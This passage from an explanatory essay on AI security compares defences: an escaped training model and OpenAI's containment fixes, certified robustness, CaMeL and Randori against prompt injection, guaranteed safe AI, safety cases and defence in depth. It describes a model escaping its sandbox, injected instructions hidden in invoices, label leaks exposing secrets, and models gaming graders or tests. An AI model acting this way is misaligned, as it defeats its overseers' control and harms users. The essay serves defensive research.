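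The repairs after July had cut detection time from weeks to minutes, but they had not removed the holes, and the step between detecting a problem and stopping it was also faulty. A drill that deliberately triggered the shutdown might well have revealed this fault, so a defender of test-and-patch could say that OpenAI had tested too little. A proponent of the security mindset would point out that safety had again depended on a filter having no gaps and on a shutdown that nobody could be sure would work.

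OpenAI paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, and decided not to resume training the model that had escaped. In October it also ended internet access for frontier models during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). By November, OpenAI was using its strongest models to continually test the containment, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

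Removing internet access is a different kind of repair from blocking the latest route out, because developers no longer have to tell permitted connections from forbidden ones, which the filter had failed to do. They still have to make sure that no connection remains, and models now test the containment for them by searching for one.

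## Designs meant to be safe without finding every flaw

According to the security mindset argument, developers should make repairs like cutting off internet access, which remove an assumption instead of blocking one more route. That advice helps only if such repairs exist for the failures that matter.

MIRI's dialogue on security gives an everyday example. Companies sent automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, and assumed that replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. A company could try to estimate how likely this was, but it could also keep the original text out of all bounced messages, which limits the harm even if its estimate is wrong.

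AI researchers have built or proposed several designs with the same aim. They differ greatly in how much anyone has demonstrated.

### Certificates for image classifiers

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary image classifier into one that provably resists small changes to an image. The developer makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common label as the answer. An attacker who slightly alters the original image also slightly alters every noisy copy, but this can change only a limited share of the labels.

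Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. If the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than R can alter the result, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ^-1(p_A) − Φ^-1(p_B))

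Φ^-1 is the conversion to standard deviations that Ford and colleagues used. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies are labelled "cat" 90 per cent of the time and "dog" 10 per cent of the time. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. If the split were 99 to 1, R would be about 1.16.

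The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works. Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that would produce the observed votes and identified the one that would lose its majority soonest as an attacker altered the image. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, and even it keeps its majority up to a distance of R from the original image. No attack within that distance can succeed, however cleverly the attacker searches. The defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke had no such proof.

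The developer has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the leading label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p_A, which left at most a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius can be no larger than about 3.8σ, and ten times as many copies would raise this maximum only to about 4.3σ. Adding more noise also raises this maximum but makes the images harder to classify.

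At a radius of 0.5, the best smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 49 per cent of ImageNet images, and its ordinary accuracy was 67 per cent. At a radius of 3, the best one was certifiably correct on only 12 per cent, and its ordinary accuracy was 44 per cent. These radii are small. A change of size 1 could turn one value from black to white, or alter 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels out of 255. The same change spread evenly over all 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet picture would alter each by less than one level.

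Smoothing doesn't rely on attackers failing to find a damaging small change, but it still assumes that they will make only small changes. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign or replace the whole picture. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on certifying regions of other shapes, as well as negative results about what smoothing can achieve. Certificates for regions of other shapes still cover only the changes that their designers chose to include.

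That restriction is much more serious for language. A tiny change to an image's brightness values doesn't change what the picture shows, so the right label stays the same. But replacing "treat" with "cause" in a question about infections changes the right answer, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a certificate for every two-word substitution in a 20-word request would cover about 475 billion prompts. Many of them would be nonsense, some should get a different answer, and they would not include an ordinary paraphrase. Someone writing a jailbreak has no reason to stay close to any particular prompt, so it is unclear what distance a certificate for language should measure.

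### Agents that can be deceived without doing much harm

Another approach accepts that a malicious message may deceive a language model and limits what the model can do afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues applied this approach to prompt injection in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Garby, Gordon and Sands explain the design and report their own tests of it in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026).

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice. A privileged model reads only this request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. A separate, quarantined model reads the invoice. It can return values to the program but can't use any tools. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the user's bank statements to a stranger, no email is sent, because the program has no step that sends email.

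The attacker could still put a false account number in the invoice. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and checks the labels before any sensitive action, a technique called information-flow control. For example, a policy might forbid payments to an account number that came from an email.

The design does not assume that a model or detector can tell malicious text from ordinary text, an assumption that Nasr and colleagues' attacks repeatedly violated. However, it has a major drawback. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, three times each, and then repeated the tasks with nine different attacks. They also ran their own system, Randori, on the same tasks. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, so the totals differ.

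| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

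The policy checks stopped every attack but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. Because there were only 16 different tasks, the true completion rates could differ from the measured rates by 20 percentage points or more.

Separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks even without the checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the program that the task required contained no step the attacker could use. These figures may understate the value of the checks, because the attacks were standard ones and an attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the other 47 combinations. One task also showed how the separation can fail. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, so the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined the action.

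Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's label tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program changes it in a step that depends on secret data. If the program skips that step, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value shows this. A program with this structure could reveal whether a bank balance is above some threshold.

Another leak came from ordinary Python code, outside the label tracking, that reruns a program after it fails. Each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret through whether a policy blocks it, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Fourteen bits are enough for a four-digit PIN. CaMeL no longer relied on the model's judgement, but it still relied on the label-tracking software being correct.

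Randori is written in LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label and every operation updates it. Using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, Garby and colleagues proved that secret data can't affect what an outsider sees, except by affecting whether a program finishes. Applied to trust instead of secrecy, the same result means untrusted data can't affect trusted actions. The proof covers every program in the language that doesn't deliberately relax the labels, including programs a model writes as it goes.

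Under the stricter rules, if a program failed while handling untrusted data, the error message would make the next attempt untrusted too. Randori therefore tests its program on invented data until it runs, and only then uses the real account.

Randori's planning model can also endorse a piece of outside data, declaring in advance that the program can trust it. Without endorsement, Randori completed 26 attempts instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5, and 30 instead of 36 with a third model, Qwen3.7-plus. With endorsement, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded across the three models. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't block this attack without also blocking the task, because the task requires the agent to follow the instructions in the file.

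Other new systems face the same trade-off. TypeGuard, which uses the programming language Haskell, resisted all 105 attacks on a set of workplace chat tasks, but it completed only 8 of 21 tasks with its policies on, compared with 15 with them off. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's designers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful actions, which would make safety depend on the user's attention. TACIT, which uses the language Scala to stop agents from sending secret data to the wrong place, resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks. The exception resulted from the benchmark's crude text matching, which can count a harmless quotation as a successful attack.

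All these systems still depend on developers to label the data sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. None of them guarantees that what a model tells the user is true. A poisoned email can make the quarantined model return a false summary, and a user who believes it may then take a harmful action themselves.

If a program contains no endorsements, LLMbda's guarantee holds even when an attacker fully controls the model that wrote the program, because the program can do only what the tools allow. The design could therefore also limit a model with harmful aims of its own. But Garby and colleagues tested it on a simulated bank that was itself part of the program, and left modelling real external tools to future work. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by finding holes in the systems around them, which a proof about the agent's own software doesn't cover.

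### Proofs about effects on the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose proving limits on an AI system's effects on the world outside the computer. They argue that red-teaming can find faults but can't reliably quantify the remaining risk, especially when attackers may be more skilful than the testers. Testers studied ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

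Some advocates of safe-by-design AI compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. After engineers developed a deeper theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade.

Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes. If a full proof is impossible, the verifier may instead give an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

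A simple invented example is an AI that controls a water heater. According to the world model, the water warms by at most 2°C a minute while the heater is on and doesn't warm at all while it is off. The specification requires the water to stay below 90°C. The AI checks the temperature once a minute and turns the heater off at 85°C or above. Since the AI leaves the heater on only when the water is below 85°C, the water can't reach 87°C before the next check. The verifier can therefore prove, without any testing, that the system is safe for every possible sequence of temperatures.

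If a pump fails and the water warms by 6°C a minute, it could reach almost 91°C. The proof is still valid, but its assumptions no longer match the heater.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this limitation by defining the guarantee as relative to the world model. They ask for a model that covers every relevant effect and, where possible, assumes the worst. If the heater's designers had allowed for 5°C a minute, the same proof would have worked with a safety margin, but it would still have failed at 6°C a minute. Developers could also use several world models at once to reflect their uncertainty, but that helps only if at least one is close enough to the truth.

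The probability of harm is at most the probability of harm if the model used in a safety proof is right, plus the probability that the model is wrong. If developers prove that the first probability is one in a billion but are only 99 per cent sure of their model, the probability of harm could still be as high as about 1 per cent.

Optimization pressure makes the problem worse, as it did for Alex Turner's grader. If breaking a safety rule would help an AI reach its goal, a search over many plans will favour those that break the rule in ways the world model misses. The worst-case assumptions that Dalrymple and colleagues insist on are a sensible response, but the more situations a model must allow for, the fewer useful actions the verifier can approve.

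The specification can also be wrong. A rule against harming people needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Theoretical proposals exist for both, though Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to define in general. If either definition is poor, a proof that an AI follows the rule could be correct but useless, like the proof about John McLean's imaginary computer.

During 2026, AI systems became far better at writing proofs that a computer can check. This helps with the verifier, since writing such proofs by hand was too slow to be practical for early security kernels such as DEC's. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so developers can use a proof written by an AI they don't trust. They still have to read the statement of the theorem carefully, because an AI rewarded for proving things may choose a statement that is easy to prove.

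The new ability helps much less with the other two parts. Mathematicians begin with exact definitions, and their theorems don't depend on physical equipment working. Software is almost as exact, because programming languages have precise rules. Garby and colleagues' agent shows that machine-checked security proofs for AI tools are already practical on a small scale, and proofs about sandboxes, permission systems and network filters seem likely to take less work soon. But nobody has an equally exact description of a hospital, a financial market or a person a chatbot is advising.

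Guaranteed safe AI would not depend on test cases resembling the situations a system will meet later, but it would still depend on the world model covering everything relevant and on the specification ruling out what people actually fear. The 2024 paper proposes a research programme and does not demonstrate the method on a general-purpose AI system.

### Safety cases

A safety case can combine a proof about one component with test results for another, so developers can write one now. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and describes its spread to health care, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning. A case applies to one use in one setting, and its owners are supposed to keep it up to date as long as the system operates.

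A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not cause serious harm outside the company", and divides it into smaller claims, each supported by an argument and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence available for AI, including experiments, studies of a model's internal mechanisms, expert judgement, formal proofs and records of real use. It also explains why the method fits AI awkwardly. Aviation and nuclear engineers usually know a system's boundaries and how it can fail, and its design stays much the same for years, whereas a language model's abilities can change with each round of training.

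OpenAI published its first guidelines for training on 28 September 2026, eight days after a model escaped from a restricted training environment. The requirements appear in detail in a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The developers must cover three subjects before they start or continue a frontier reinforcement learning run:

- For alignment training, they must review the data, improve the graders and repair environments that reward cheating. They must also track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognizes a test.
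- For containment, they must secure both the sandbox and the computers it runs on, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.
- For monitoring, they must show that their monitors catch a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert by a deadline, the run must pause automatically.

A different staff member then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes up the results in a dissent report. The training team must reply. Senior leaders review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

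By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release.

The new rules require an argument that a run is safe, and losing part of that argument is a reason to stop. Under plain test-and-patch, a run continues unless someone finds a serious fault. The dissent report also comes close to the habit that Yudkowsky recommended, because its author looks for false assumptions as well as failures. Before the automatic shutdown failed in September, for example, a dissenter might have asked for evidence that it worked.

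Much of the evidence still comes from the methods that the argument criticizes. The containment section relies on continual red-teaming and patching, and the monitoring section relies on known kinds of misbehaviour. If a safety case cites red-teamers' failure to find a way out, it can be no stronger than their search. Putting that result in a formal document adds no evidence and may make readers more confident than they should be.

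An argument becomes less reliable as it depends on more uncertain claims. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. MIRI's dialogue recommends arguments in which any one of several reasons would be enough over arguments in which every reason has to hold.

With a safety case, developers therefore no longer assume that a system is safe because nobody has found a serious fault, but they still assume that the evidence covers the failures that matter and that reviewers will stop a run when it doesn't. OpenAI's reviewers are the company's own leaders, though the guidelines also give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the case.

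### Whether layers of imperfect defences are enough

None of these designs guarantees good judgement in a language model. Someone protecting a chatbot today can't prove that it will give safe advice, and may reasonably argue that several imperfect defences are the best protection available. OpenAI trains models to behave well, runs them in sandboxes, blocks dangerous outputs and monitors what gets through, an approach it calls "defense in depth".

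If five layers of defence fail independently and each misses 10 per cent of attacks, only one attack in 100,000 gets past all five. But if 1 per cent of attacks use a trick that defeats every layer, about 1 per cent get through, a thousand times as many.

Layers also provide much less protection if attackers can work on them separately. A lock with three dials of 1,000 settings each has a billion combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, a thief needs at most 3,000 tries. An AI service that reveals which safeguard blocked a request gives attackers a similar advantage, so developers have good reason to keep refusals uninformative.

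Some layers fail in different ways. CaMeL's policy checks stopped attacks that got past the separation between its two models, and disconnecting a network cable doesn't rely on a classifier recognising an attack. Two classifiers trained on similar data probably miss many of the same attacks. Developers can measure this overlap by counting how many of the attacks that beat one layer also beat the next. If a filter stops 90 per cent of all attacks but only 40 per cent of those that got past the previous filter, the 40 per cent figure measures how much protection it adds.

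Yudkowsky wanted a solid primary defence in front of any backups, and added that backups should not make the system harder to understand or give attackers new openings. In MIRI's dialogue, an amateur without a solid primary defence invents twenty clever codes and applies them one after another, reasoning that they can't all be breakable. The US National Security Agency gives the result to an intern, who cracks it in an afternoon. The twenty codes fail together because the same person made the same kinds of mistake in all of them. If a developer builds every safeguard from similar language models, the safeguards could all fail together for the same reason.
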